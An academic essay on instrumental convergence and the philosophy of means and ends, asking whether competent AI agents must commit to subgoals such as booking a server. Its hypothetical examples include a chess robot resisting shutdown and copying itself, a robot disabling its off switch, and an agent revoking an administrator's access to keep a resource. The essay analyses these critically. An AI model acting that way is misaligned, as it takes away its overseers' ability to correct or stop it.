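# Does Competent Pursuit of Goals Commit an AI Agent to Its Subgoals?

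## Means, ends and the prediction that AI agents will share subgoals

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI agents built for very different purposes would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because continued operation, money and computing power help with almost any purpose. Researchers who worry about advanced AI use it to predict how a system might behave when nobody knows exactly what its goals are. An agent that is at all competent at reaching its ends must take means to them, but there is an older dispute in the philosophy of action about whether it must also commit to those means, keeping to them unless something new comes up. The prediction that very different agents will seek the same things and hold on to them seems to require some commitment of this kind.

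A small example can illustrate most of the argument. On Monday a manager asks an AI agent, a program that plans and acts on a company's computers without step-by-step direction, to deliver a sales report by Friday. The data are too large for the machine the agent runs on, so it needs several hours on a bigger server. People book that server through a shared calendar, and the agent reserves Thursday afternoon.

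An *end* is what an agent is trying to bring about, here the delivery of the report. A *means* is something that helps to bring about an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) treats means as actions, intentions and choices rather than the tools they use, so strictly speaking the agent's means is reserving and using the server. A means may cause the end, form part of it, meet a precondition for it or prevent something that would block it, and it may offer only a chance of success. A *subgoal* is something an agent pursues because it is a means to a further end, and a *final end* is something it pursues for its own sake. Having the server on Thursday is a subgoal. Delivering the report could also be a subgoal if the agent's final end were the manager's approval, but it is simpler to treat delivering the report as the final end.

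*Competent means-end pursuit* is reliably finding and taking effective means to one's ends across varied circumstances. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" in a similar sense, for skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. An agent can have attitudes that fit together without being competent in this sense. In an example from the encyclopedia, someone who wants a gin and tonic mistakes petrol for gin and pours it into the tonic. This person is coherent enough, but has not found an effective means to a drink.

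### Means-end coherence

We are instrumentally irrational, on the short definition that Way gives in *Instrumental Rationality*, when we fail to take necessary and effective means to our ends. Turning that into an exact requirement takes some care. In the version on which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds considerable agreement, an agent is incoherent if three things are true of it at a single time *t*:

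- it intends at *t* to achieve the end E;
- it believes at *t* that it will achieve E only if it intends at *t* to take the means M;
- it does not intend at *t* to take M.

The second condition requires the agent to believe three things. It must believe that the means is necessary. If it thinks another server would do just as well, it can decline to book this one without being incoherent. It must also believe that *intending* the means is necessary. If it thinks the scheduling software assigns slots automatically, it can expect to get its slot without intending to book it. Finally, it must believe that it has to intend the means *now*. If it thinks the calendar stays open until Wednesday, it can put off the booking on Monday and trust itself to do it later. Failing to intend the booking therefore makes the agent incoherent only if it believes that no other server will do, that the slot will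 not be assigned automatically and that bookings close within the hour. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz concluded that occasions for this kind of incoherence may be very rare.

Some philosophers think the focus on necessary means is too narrow, and want a theory that also covers means an agent could do without. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe good practical reasoning in general. But the strict requirement to intend necessary means has the widest support, and it is much too weak to support the prediction that AI agents will share subgoals. More money or computing power would help with most projects, but few projects make it necessary to intend now to get more.

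Suppose the agent is incoherent because it intends to deliver the report and believes that it will do so only if it now intends to book the server, but doesn't intend to book it. Philosophers disagree about what rationality then requires of the agent, and their answers depend on where they put the word "required".

*Narrow scope:* if the agent intends E and believes that intending M is necessary, then it is required to intend M.

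*Wide scope:* the agent is required to be such that, if it intends E and believes that intending M is necessary, it intends M.

On the narrow-scope reading, an agent that has the end and the belief is required to intend the booking. Philosophers call this inference detachment. The wide-scope reading does not allow it, because the requirement applies to the combination of end, belief and intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to comply with the wide-scope requirement: intend the means, drop the end, or abandon the belief that intending the means is necessary. The agent could therefore comply by booking the server or by giving up on the report.

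The main argument for wide scope concerns bad ends. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending to kill a rival. On the narrow reading, he is rationally required to intend the killing. If "required" implies "ought", then he ought to intend murder merely because he has an end that he believes requires it. Wide scope avoids this conclusion because he can also comply by giving up his intention to stay in power.

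Defenders of narrow scope object that some ways of restoring coherence are better than others. An agent that stopped believing it needed the server merely because it did not yet intend to book one would be reasoning badly, yet it would satisfy the wide-scope requirement. Wide-scope theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) reports, that separate rules govern which attitudes an agent may base on which others. That reply seems reasonable. But if an agent that abandons the report is as coherent as one that books the server, we can predict from coherence that an agent will book the server only if we assume it keeps the report as its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

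Everything so far concerns an agent's attitudes at a single time. But an agent could intend both the report and the booking on Monday, neither on Tuesday, and both again on Wednesday, though nothing has happened in between. Its attitudes are coherent at every moment, so if something is wrong with it, the fault must lie in how its attitudes on different days relate to each other.

Requirements of this second kind are called diachronic, and they are hard to formulate. Limited agents need time to adjust their attitudes, and how much time depends on the agent and the circumstances, so no fixed interval looks right. Wide scope adds a further difficulty. Suppose the requirement links Monday's end and belief to Tuesday's intention. By Tuesday the agent can no longer change what it intended and believed on Monday, so it can comply only by intending the means, and it loses the freedom that made wide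 scope attractive. Even so, according to the encyclopedia's entry, it is somewhat less controversial that at least some requirements apply across time. Its examples are requirements of persistence, which prohibit abandoning beliefs or intentions arbitrarily and which John Broome, Michael Bratman and John Brunero have discussed. The question about commitment is in large part whether competent agents are subject to such a requirement and whether it extends to their subgoals.

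### The instrumental convergence thesis

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the prediction its first influential form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. The paper argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Goal-seeking systems would try to model and improve themselves. Self-improving systems would spell out their goals as utility functions, which assign each outcome a number based on how desirable it is, and would guard those functions against modification. They would also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

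Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, uses the running example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets someone switch it off, and it will act to prevent that. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources. The reasoning assumes that the robot chooses whatever maximizes expected utility, the average desirability of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Omohundro defends this assumption by pointing out that others can exploit agents who depart from it. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle.

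Bostrom adopted the idea and credited Omohundro with it, but disliked the word "drive", which suggests a felt urge. Most people file tax returns because doing so averts trouble that would interfere with many of their other aims, but they don't feel a drive to do so. Bostrom paired the prediction with a second claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. If that is right, an observer who knows that a system is intelligent can infer little about its ends, but may still be able to infer something about its means.

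Bostrom's formulation of the instrumental convergence thesis has two parts. There are several things whose attainment would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, and this holds across a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom takes this to imply that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The paper goes through five:

- *Self-preservation.* An agent that is still around later can act for its goal later.
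- *Goal preservation*, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to go on serving its present final goal if it still has that goal.
- *Cognitive enhancement.* Better reasoning tends to produce better decisions.
- *Technological perfection.* More efficient methods get more of what the agent wants out of the same inputs.
- *Resource acquisition.* Matter, energy and computing power can serve nearly any project.

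An afternoon on a server is a small, temporary case of resource acquisition, the last item on Bostrom's list. Bostrom hedges the list more than later summaries suggest. An agent must weigh the drawbacks of technology against its benefits, and an agent without easy ways of gathering resources may find that gathering more is not worth the effort. Even where the thesis holds, it predicts the kinds of things an agent will pursue, but not the particular actions it will take to pursue them.

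Most of the criticism has focused on the step from what would be valuable for an agent to have to what the agent will probably seek. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that the official thesis contains this inference, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also separates usefulness from pursuit. Current usage is inconsistent. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines a convergent instrumental goal simply as something useful for a wide range of final goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which is critical of the idea, presents it as moving from the claim that power and resources will help with any goal to the expectation that superintelligent agents will "do everything they can" to get them.

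*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that if a machine's goal is to play good chess, and being off means playing none, then the machine should try to keep itself from being turned off. Omohundro's longer *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) develops the argument in more stages. More resources usually allow better outcomes, so a rational system develops subgoals to acquire them, and it then hardens itself, stores its data redundantly and defends against intrusion. Worried readers normally take the thesis to cover four steps: a means is useful, and the agent adopts it, persists in it and protects it.

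### From a useful server to a protected one

Suppose that on Monday the agent has a 90 percent chance of delivering the report on time with the server and a 20 percent chance without it. The server is then *useful* for the task, whether or not the agent ever thinks of booking it. Many agents with other assignments, such as rendering a film or testing a drug model, could use the same server, so in this first sense their ends converge on it.

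*Adoption*, coming to pursue a means, requires more. The agent has to notice that the server would help, which Bostrom expects of more intelligent agents. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that this may require a system to understand that it is a program and that it achieves more with more computing power. The server also has to be better than the alternatives. If the manager is willing to supply a smaller data set that raises the chance of success to 95 percent, a competent agent asks for the data set and leaves the calendar alone. Arbital gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco on a $20,000 plane ticket but could also get there on a $400 one.

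Pursuing a useful means can also set back an agent's other ends. Gallow grants that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. A means-end coherent agent has to adopt a useful means only if it keeps its end and believes that it must intend that means now. In other cases, someone who predicts that the agent will adopt the means needs to show that the means is better than what the agent could do instead.

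By Tuesday the booking is in the calendar, but a second server, equally fast, comes free for the same afternoon. The agent could switch, and switch back on Wednesday, without being incoherent or endangering the report. If it stays with the first server, it shows *persistence*. The booking may simply stand until someone cancels it. The agent may compare the servers again each morning and find that switching is not worth the trouble. Or it may regard the matter as settled and not compare them at all. Only the last of these is *commitment*, a settled intention that the agent does not reopen unless a new consideration arises.

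A new consideration is a change in the agent's information, circumstances or ends that bears on whether to continue. If the manager halves the data, so that the agent's own machine can process it, even a committed agent may give up the server. Bostrom restricts his argument for goal preservation to final goals, so it gives no reason to expect the agent to hold on to this subgoal. He adds that an intelligent agent will "routinely want to change its subgoals" in the light of new information and insight.

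*Protection* means acting to stop others, or one's later self, from taking a means away. On Wednesday an administrator prepares to give the agent's Thursday slot to another team. The agent might explain its deadline and ask to keep the slot, lock the calendar, or revoke the administrator's access. It might instead leave the booking alone, then use the server if it still has the slot and make a new plan if it doesn't, in which case it has persisted without protecting anything.

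Each protective act is a further means that needs its own justification, because it has its own drawbacks and may not work. An article in Scientific American describes a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee and says it would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch. The incentive is easy to see when being switched off would defeat the robot's only purpose and nothing else weighs against disabling the switch. But an agent that locks an administrator out of the calendar may be suspended before Friday and fail to produce its report.

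A means to a means can also undermine the end in less obvious ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a case from Ryan Millsap in which Kenny has reason to bake a loaf and a cake for a display about Marie Antoinette. He could bake a giant loaf, but that would use up all the flour, leaving none for the cake. Arbital describes the same dependence on the end in chess programs, which often seem to protect their pawns but sacrifice one whenever that gives a better chance of checkmate.

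Some philosophers think that pursuing an end over time requires commitment, in the form of settled intentions, so an agent that has booked the server should keep to its plan until a new consideration arises. Others think recalculation is enough. The agent can work out the best means at each moment, giving no weight to Monday's decision as such, and will keep or defend the booking for as long as it calculates that doing so is best. A third view is that the agent has latitude, because an end like a finished report can usually be reached by different means and at different times. The agent may let Thursday's slot go and still be pursuing the report competently.

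## Reasoning about means and thinking in the course of acting

On Monday the agent works out that the bigger server would help it deliver the report, and it decides to book the server. This is *instrumental reasoning*, the step from an end and a belief about means to a new intention or judgement about what to do. By Thursday afternoon the agent has finished reasoning and is processing the data. If it understands that it is doing this in order to deliver the report, it is engaged in *instrumental practical thinking*, which is an agent's understanding, while it acts, of what it is doing as being for the sake of its end. This understanding lasts only as long as the action, whereas the intention that reasoning produced might remain after the manager cancels the report.

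These labels are not standard, and philosophers separate the two kinds of thinking differently. According to Small's *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (2022), Bratman and Broome think practical reasoning moves from an intention, through beliefs, to another intention. Jonathan Dancy and Eric Wiland think it ends in an action. G. E. M. Anscombe agreed, but denied that an agent has to go through any steps to get there. *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought* (O'Connell, 2024) uses the term "instrumental thoughts" for thoughts that identify one action as a means to another, which could cover both kinds.

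### The man at the pump

Much of this discussion goes back to an example in Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man is moving his arm up and down to pump poisoned water into the cistern of a house, intending to poison the people who live there. If asked why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is pumping water. He is pumping to fill the cistern, and filling it to poison the household. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that an answer to "Why?" is often a further description of the same action, so a series of these questions reveals an order among the descriptions.

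Anscombe concluded that the man performs one action with four descriptions, each giving the means to the next. Each description also depends on the circumstances. Moving his arm counts as pumping because the handle belongs to a working pump, and pumping counts as poisoning because of what is in the water. Some true descriptions of an action are not part of this series of means and ends. In an example from God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man knows he is sawing a plank but not that he is making a squeaky noise, so he does not make the noise intentionally.

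The man at the pump need not have thought through these steps. Anscombe thought it would be "quite absurd" to read them as a record of mental events, because the order is there whenever someone acts with an intention. But Small holds that the man knows what he is doing and why, even if his mind is on something else. When he answers the question, he is neither working out a reason on the spot nor reporting an inner monologue.

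Small also adopts an argument from Anselm Müller which suggests that this kind of understanding is more basic than reasoning. When the agent works out how to deliver the report, it does so for the sake of delivering the report. If it could connect its reasoning with that purpose only by reasoning further, it would have to connect the further reasoning in the same way, and so on without end. So at some point it must understand what it is doing as for the sake of its end, without having to reason its way to that understanding.

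Anscombe proposed that someone cannot do one thing in order that another will happen while accepting that the second won't happen if they do the first. We can use this condition to test what a subgoal is for. Suppose the manager tells the agent that the report can't go out this week even if the agent uses the server, and the agent accepts this but keeps its slot. It is then no longer keeping the slot in order to deliver the report by Friday. It may be keeping it out of inertia or for some other end.

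Writers on AI have used parts of this framework, although none seems to have applied the contrast between reasoning and thinking in action to instrumental convergence by name. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) starts from Anscombe's distinction between intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. It applies the idea of intentional action to AI agents and examines their behaviour against a model of what they know. The model is a Markov decision process, which sets out the possible states of a situation and the probable results of each action. This method can show that an agent's behaviour fits an end, but not whether the agent arrived at that behaviour by reasoning.

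Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, comes closer to the convergence thesis. Fourie uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what an end requires if it is to be reached. A house, for example, requires bricks and beams in a certain arrangement. Designers and users impose ends on AI systems, and a system that plans far ahead may need to acquire more resources when they are scarce, even if nobody specified this as a goal. Fourie doubts that engineers can eliminate such tendencies and therefore recommends managing them, for example by shortening planning horizons.

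Hypothetical necessity relates an end to the conditions it requires, and Fourie says that this is not yet a claim about deliberation. The account describes an order like the one in the pump example, but it leaves out the man's knowledge of that order. It also covers only what an end requires. Few ends strictly require the things on Bostrom's list, so Fourie's argument covers only part of the thesis.

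### Actions made up of smaller actions

Michael Thompson develops Anscombe's idea by looking at actions in progress. In an example from *Naive and sophisticated action theories* (Speaks, 2009), a cook is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette. Thompson calls this a naive explanation, because it explains one action by another. A sophisticated explanation would appeal to a mental state, such as her wanting an omelette. *Intentions and Intentionality* (Bianchin, 2015) presents Thompson's theory as an alternative to accounts that rely on sophisticated explanations.

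Thompson thinks philosophers have neglected naive explanation, which explains what someone is doing by what else they are doing. *Breaking News* (2009) quotes an analogy Thompson uses to make the point. Money and credit presuppose a way of life in which barter makes sense, but people could barter without having either. A theorist who insisted that every barter was really a pair of simultaneous purchases on credit would be explaining the more basic practice by one that depends on it. Thompson sees the same mistake in theories of action that leave no room for naive explanation.

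When the cook breaks the eggs, she is already making an omelette, even though no omelette exists yet, and breaking the eggs is part of making it. As Small reports, Thompson holds that intentional actions characteristically have parts that are themselves intentional actions, performed as means to the whole. On this account, the agent that books the server on Monday has already begun to produce the report.

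*Thompson's "Naïve Action Theory"* (2011) points out that Thompson's theory has trouble with both the smallest and the widest actions. Elijah Millgram objects that blinking, or reading a stop sign at a glance, does not seem to have component parts. Thompson could reply that these are not intentional actions, or that they have more than one step. The objection matters little for subgoals that take days, which have many parts. The widest action is harder to explain. If someone asks the cook why she is making an omelette, she may have no larger action to mention, and Thompson does not claim that she must have one.

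### What an end leaves open

In another of Anscombe's examples, a man over sixty believes that Vitamin X is good for men of his age and that pigs' tripe is full of it. He sees some tripe and takes a helping. He has reasoned well, but he has not proved that he should eat the tripe. He might be a vegetarian, or already full, or have taken a vitamin pill that morning. Eating the tripe is sufficient for getting the vitamin but not necessary, and Anscombe thought that people who pursue an objective usually have a choice of means.

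Many philosophers accept reasoning from an end to a means as valid only when the means is necessary, because ordinary logic supports that inference. If there is to be a report, and there will be no report unless the agent uses the server, then the agent is to use the server. But if either of two servers would do equally well, the agent can't deduce in this way that it is to book a particular one. Small argues that this view puts necessity where sufficiency should be. A necessary step is a means only if it belongs to a set of steps that are together sufficient. A driver can't get to work without turning on the engine, but there is no point in turning it on if the garage door won't open. Similarly, if the finance department permanently refuses the agent access to the sales figures, booking the server is no longer a means to the report, although the report would still be impossible without it.

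Anthony Kenny tried to give reasoning to sufficient means a logic of its own, with rules that never lead from a satisfactory plan to an unsatisfactory one. But these rules let an agent move from the objective of delivering a report to a plan to deliver it and do anything else compatible with the agent's objectives, such as collecting spare passwords. Anscombe took this as a sign that something was wrong with Kenny's view. Small agrees, because an agent cannot do something for the sake of an objective if it contributes nothing to that objective. So extra resources must contribute to the objective to become a subgoal, and it is not enough that having them would do no harm. Bostrom's argument meets this requirement only where the particular resources would help achieve the particular end.

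### Does valuing the end affect what counts as a means?

According to what O'Connell calls the Theoretical Conception, whether the server is a means to the report does not depend on how the agent values the report. The agent could in principle discover the correct means without considering whether the end is worth pursuing. O'Connell instead defends a Practical Conception, according to which an agent's reasons for acting directly determine the content of its thoughts about means.

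O'Connell argues that the Theoretical Conception can't explain how agents identify means to their ends, because it ignores how their reasons shape what counts as a means. An agent's reasons show what the agent sees as good about its ends. O'Connell concludes that agents can successfully specify means to their final ends only if they conceive of those ends as intrinsically good. This conclusion challenges Humean theories, which explain action by desires, and decision-theoretic models, which use preferences, since neither requires an agent to regard anything as good.

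The sales report illustrates why somemight accept this. The agent could avoid needing the server by leaving out half of the company's regions. That isn't a means to delivering the report if the manager wants to decide which regional offices to keep, but it may be if the manager only wants a rough figure for a slide. To know whether it is a means, the agent needs to know what the report is for, which the words "a sales report by Friday" don't specify.

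A defender of the Theoretical Conception can include all of this in the description of the end. Suppose the end is a report accurate enough for choosing between regional offices. Whether half the data will produce such a report is then a question about statistics, and someone who hopes to sabotage the choice can answer it as well as the manager can. On this view, the agent's values determine its end, but which means lead to that end is a factual question. O'Connell's side could reply that no description of the end is complete, and that an agent fills the gaps using its sense of the task's purpose. But a sufficiently detailed ranking of outcomes would also fill the gaps, and an agent could have such a ranking without thinking that any of the outcomes was good.

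Aurel Kolnai and Bernard Williams also support the Theoretical Conception. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* notes that they held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, and that instrumental reasoning reduces to theoretical reasoning. Anscombe's later work offers a further argument. Suppose that plants will grow spectacularly if they are fed certain substances, and that they will be fed these substances if the soil contains them. A gardener who wants spectacular growth can use these two facts to decide what to put in the soil, and an observer who finds the substances there can use the same facts to predict the growth.

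Small rejects this neutral core. The gardener needs the thought "I can do this by doing that", and whether it is true depends partly on the gardener's own skill and knowledge. In a case Small takes from Anton Ford, someone knows that cutting the wire to the detonator would disarm a bomb but can't tell which wire it is, so the knowledge is useless. This gives O'Connell only limited help, because it is a good reason to think that means depend on what an agent can do, but not that they depend on how the agent values its end.

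The defence seems good enough for predictions about AI. Chess programs find effective moves very reliably, and nobody needs to suppose that they conceive of checkmate as good. O'Connell could answer that such programs don't have instrumental thoughts in the relevant sense. That may be true, but the convergence thesis is a prediction about what systems will do, whether or not they have such thoughts.

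### Two pictures of a subgoal

We can think of a subgoal as a separate state. On Monday the agent formed an intention to use the server, which now sits beside its intention to deliver the report, like two lines on a to-do list. If the manager crosses out the line about the report, the line about the server stays until someone crosses it out too. Delegation can have the same result. Suppose the agent starts a second agent and instructs it only to secure the server for Thursday afternoon. If the manager cancels the report and nobody tells the second agent, it will keep working to secure the server.

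Alternatively, a subgoal may be a part of the larger action that does not exist apart from it. Using the server is then just what producing the report involves on Thursday afternoon, and once the agent stops producing the report, it has no subgoal left to pursue. Thompson's account and Frey (2023) both suggest this view. Frey argues that in a typical intentional action, the agent's own practical thought constitutes the structure of parts and whole.

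Small's contrast with belief also supports it. Someone who infers from the forecast that it will rain believes the same thing as someone who infers it from the clouds. But an agent's purpose in taking a means can affect what it has to do to take it. To reserve the server for a sales report, an agent has to reserve enough hours, with the right software, to produce that report. An agent with a film to render would have to reserve it differently.

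John Wentworth and David Lorell apply much the same picture to AI in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025). They imagine a baker whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake and who has run out of cocoa powder. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done, but if it melts while the baker is out buying cocoa, the cocoa is no use. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore comes with implicit constraints against ruining the other things the cake needs.

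A chef who bakes a cake to help a restaurant succeed will leave clean plates and counter space for the other chefs. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that AI could be made safer by building systems whose goals are all of this kind. They grant that the chef might still be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city, because the chef's restraint comes from an end that only the chefs share. The chef might also fight off anyone who tried to take the cocoa before the cake was finished. An agent can fiercely protect a subgoal while pursuing the end it serves, even if the subgoal has no value to the agent apart from that end.

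People mostly behave as the second picture suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) that they don't usually drive to the supermarket if they know the chocolate is gone. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains that the value of a means depends on the future it is expected to lead to. An agent that stores its subgoals as separate items therefore has to keep checking them against their purposes, or it will waste effort on stale ones. If it checks well, it will behave much like an agent whose subgoals are parts of larger actions. The two will behave differently when news of a cancelled purpose does not reach whatever is holding the subgoal, as with the second agent, or when checking takes too many resources to do often.

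### Stopping for no reason

If a subgoal is part of a larger action, there seems to be a quick argument that competent pursuit requires commitment. To pursue an end is to take means to it, so an agent that stops taking the means when nothing has changed has stopped pursuing the end. An agent that drops its booking on a whim is already failing to produce the report, so we need no separate rule requiring agents to stick to their intentions. *Instrumental Normativity and the Practicable Good* (2018) develops a view that could support this argument, on which the requirement to take the means to one's end is the standard that constitutes intentional action.

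The argument is convincing about the man at the pump if pumping is his only way to poison the household. If he lets go of the handle halfway through, for no reason, and does nothing more about it, he is no longer poisoning them.

But an action can be in progress while the agent does nothing towards it. A baker is still making bread while the dough rises and he reads the newspaper. The agent is still producing the report on Wednesday, when it can only wait for its slot. Anscombe noticed that even at the pump it is hard to say exactly when the poisoning happens, since nobody has drunk the water while the man is still pumping. A gap in an agent's activity is therefore weak evidence that it has given up its end. On Small's account of projects already under way, it matters more whether the agent works out how to continue.

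An action can also continue after a change of means. Small points out that rejecting a sufficient means does not commit anyone to rejecting the end, because they can adopt another means. The man over sixty can push the tripe away and take a pill. He may not even need a reason to prefer the pill, since Small thinks people can choose one sufficient means over another for no reason. If the agent needed no reason on Monday to choose the first of two equally good servers, it is hard to see why it should need one on Tuesday to switch to the second, provided switching has no disadvantage.

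The agent's end might have been to deliver the report in the best way available. The best means would then be necessary, and dropping it would mean dropping the end. Small replies that someone who picks the pleasanter of two routes need not have been aiming at the pleasantest route all along. That seems right about most human ends, but less clearly right about an artificial agent designed to make success as probable as possible, like Omohundro's chess robot. Such an agent can't switch from a better means to a worse one without falling short of its end. But it keeps to the better means because of how the available means compare now, and Monday's decision carries no weight in that comparison. If the two servers are equally good, the agent can switch as freely as anyone else.

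So the quick argument supports something weaker than commitment. An agent pursuing the report can't give up every means to it, and can't give up the server if nothing else would work, but it can still drop this booking for another. And if the booking matters only as a means to the report, it is hard to see how dropping it could be a fault apart from its effect on the report.

Repeated switching is harder to excuse. Suppose the agent changes servers every morning, loses a few hours of preparation each time, and reaches Friday with no report. On most days it still had time to finish after the change. It never gave up its end, but it pursued that end badly. Bratman, who thinks pursuing an end requires settled intentions, can object to the first unprompted change. Sergio Tenenbaum, who thinks an end leaves the agent some freedom in choosing means, can allow most of the changes and still fault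 the week as a whole.

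## The view that pursuing an end requires settled intentions

Michael Bratman's planning theory of intention, developed in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), holds that agents whose ends take time to reach need stable intentions as well as beliefs and desires. An agent that changes servers every morning and has no report by Friday has clearly gone wrong. On Bratman's view, it first went wrong on Tuesday, when it reconsidered its settled choice of server without any new reason to.

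Bratman starts by asking, as a sceptic might, why agents should decide anything before the time comes to act. The agent could forget about the server until Thursday and then do whatever looked best. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, finds two answers in Bratman's work. Agents have limited time to deliberate, so they do better to make some decisions in advance. They also need to coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. Once the calendar shows the agent's booking, another team can plan to use the server on Friday, and the agent can ask the finance department to have the data ready by noon on Thursday. Neither arrangement is worth making if the agent is likely to change its mind on Wednesday.

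### What settled intentions do

The booking settles where the agent will process the data, but the agent must then work out further details, such as how to move the data there and which software to install. Bratman thinks plans are usually partial in this way. People decide on an end, leave the means for later, and use the plan to see what they still have to work out. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, a 1988 paper by Bratman, Israel and Pollack that turned the theory into a design for artificial agents, gives the example of someone who decides to buy a book but leaves open whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard.

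A plan also rules out options that conflict with it. If the book buyer has planned to pay in cash, she can't consistently plan to spend all her cash at lunch. She can if she has planned only to buy the book, because she might pay by card. The less detailed a plan is, the fewer options it rules out.

The disputed part of the theory is that intentions resist reconsideration. Bratman writes that "lacking new considerations" he will normally just keep an intention until the time comes to act on it. New information or a change in what he wants may lead him to reconsider. How much it takes varies, so one person might reconsider as soon as things differ slightly from what they expected, and another only after an earthquake.

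Makowski lists three considerations that Bratman offers for this resistance. First, acting on an intention changes the situation in its favour. Once the agent has copied half its data to one server, finishing there is easier than starting again elsewhere. Second, reconsidering takes time and may unsettle other decisions. Third, because agents can't work out whether each decision is worth reopening, they rely on habits, and habits that favour leaving decisions alone serve them better. An agent that recalculated from scratch every morning would also count the half-copied data in favour of staying with that server, so the first consideration gives it no reason to treat the question as settled. The case for commitment has to rest on the time and effort of thinking, the usefulness of habits and the need to coordinate.

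People often carry on with a plan without deciding whether to reconsider it. Bratman thinks this is rational if it comes from habits that are reasonable to have, and that we should judge those habits largely by their consequences. Makowski thinks Bratman's theory still favors keeping plans too much. He adds a norm of "plasticity" for agents in unstable surroundings, who frequently have to abandon intentions without stopping to reconsider them.

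### Broome's persistence requirement

Bratman describes what reasonable agents normally do. In *Rationality through Reasoning* (2013), John Broome tries to state what rationality strictly requires. Del Corral (2015), in *Diachronic Requirements on Practical Commitments*, reproduces the requirement, which Broome calls Persistence of Intention. Take two times, *t1* and a later time *t2*. Rationality requires of an agent that, if

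- it intends at *t1* to do F, and
- no cancelling event happens between the two times,

then at *t2* it either still intends to do F or is considering whether to do F.

Del Corral counts four kinds of cancelling event: dying, coming to believe that one has already done F, coming to believe that doing F is impossible, and considering whether to do F. Broome (2015) answers in *Replies* that he described three kinds and said that there were others, such as death. He also gives the examples of amnesia caused by a blow to the head and discovering new information. So if a crash erases the agent's record of its booking, the agent isn't irrational for lacking the intention the next morning.

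An agent can also comply with Persistence of Intention by reopening the question, so Monday's intention doesn't leave it with only one option on Tuesday. But this makes the requirement weaker than commitment, which rules out reopening a question unless a new consideration arises. An agent could reconsider and change its choice of server every morning without violating Persistence of Intention. Broome does think it irrational to change one's mind too often or too readily, and he says that considering can violate some other requirement, for example when an agent should be acting. But Persistence of Intention itself forbids only dropping an intention without reconsidering it.

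Del Corral argues that merely considering whether to keep an intention should not release an agent from it. Suppose you decided yesterday to tidy your desk today. This morning you find urgent emails and start to wonder whether to tidy it after all, but someone interrupts you before you decide. Broome holds that once you begin considering the question, you may drop the intention for good. Del Corral thinks you have only suspended it, because you haven't decided against it. That seems right, since otherwise an agent could escape any commitment by briefly raising the question.

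Her alternative is that an agent that intends to do something at a certain time must try to do it then, unless it has changed its mind. Broome replies that someone who intends to catch a bus by ten o'clock isn't irrational if they let ten o'clock pass without trying because their watch is slow. He also says he isn't confident in his own requirement and wouldn't be surprised if some details were wrong.

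### Can a decision create a reason?

Broome rejects a stricter requirement, under which agents must keep their intentions unless something cancels them and can't comply by reconsidering. As del Corral explains, he rejects it because it would let agents create reasons at will, which philosophers call bootstrapping. By Tuesday, the agent can't change the fact that it intended on Monday to use the server. If that fact meant that rationality required it to keep the intention, and if rational requirements give agents reasons, it would have a reason to use the server merely because it had once decided to.

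White, in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, illustrates the problem with a decision to rotate the square tiles in his bathroom by 90 degrees. He would have to tear up the tiles, turn them and fix them down again, and the floor would look the same as before. If the decision gave him a reason to take each of these steps, it would give him a reason to carry out the whole pointless project. White rejects the reply that he does have some reason to do it, but that better reasons outweigh it. He argues that reasons are supposed to guide the choice of an end, so they can't depend on which end he chooses. Reasons to take the means can't depend on that choice either, because whether an end is worth choosing depends partly on what it would take to reach it.

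An agent's reasons for taking the means to an end seem to depend on what the agent intends, not only on the end's value. Suppose White could spend the afternoon with a friend who lives to the north or at a Van Gogh exhibition to the south, and both are worth doing. If the value of seeing his friend were enough, he would have a reason to walk north even after settling on the exhibition, when walking north would only waste his time.

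Niko Kolodny and John Brunero try to avoid this result by treating intentions as evidence. A step is worth taking only if it is likely to help, and an agent's intention indicates whether it will take the remaining steps. White objects that this brings back a milder kind of bootstrapping. Suppose the exhibition is worth 10 to him and the visit 6, but he unwisely settles on the visit. He is now 90 percent likely to complete the visit if he starts walking north, and 10 percent likely to reach the exhibition if he starts walking south. Multiplying value by probability gives his reason to walk north a strength of 5.4 and his reason to walk south a strength of 1. His unwise choice has therefore given him more reason to pursue the visit than the exhibition.

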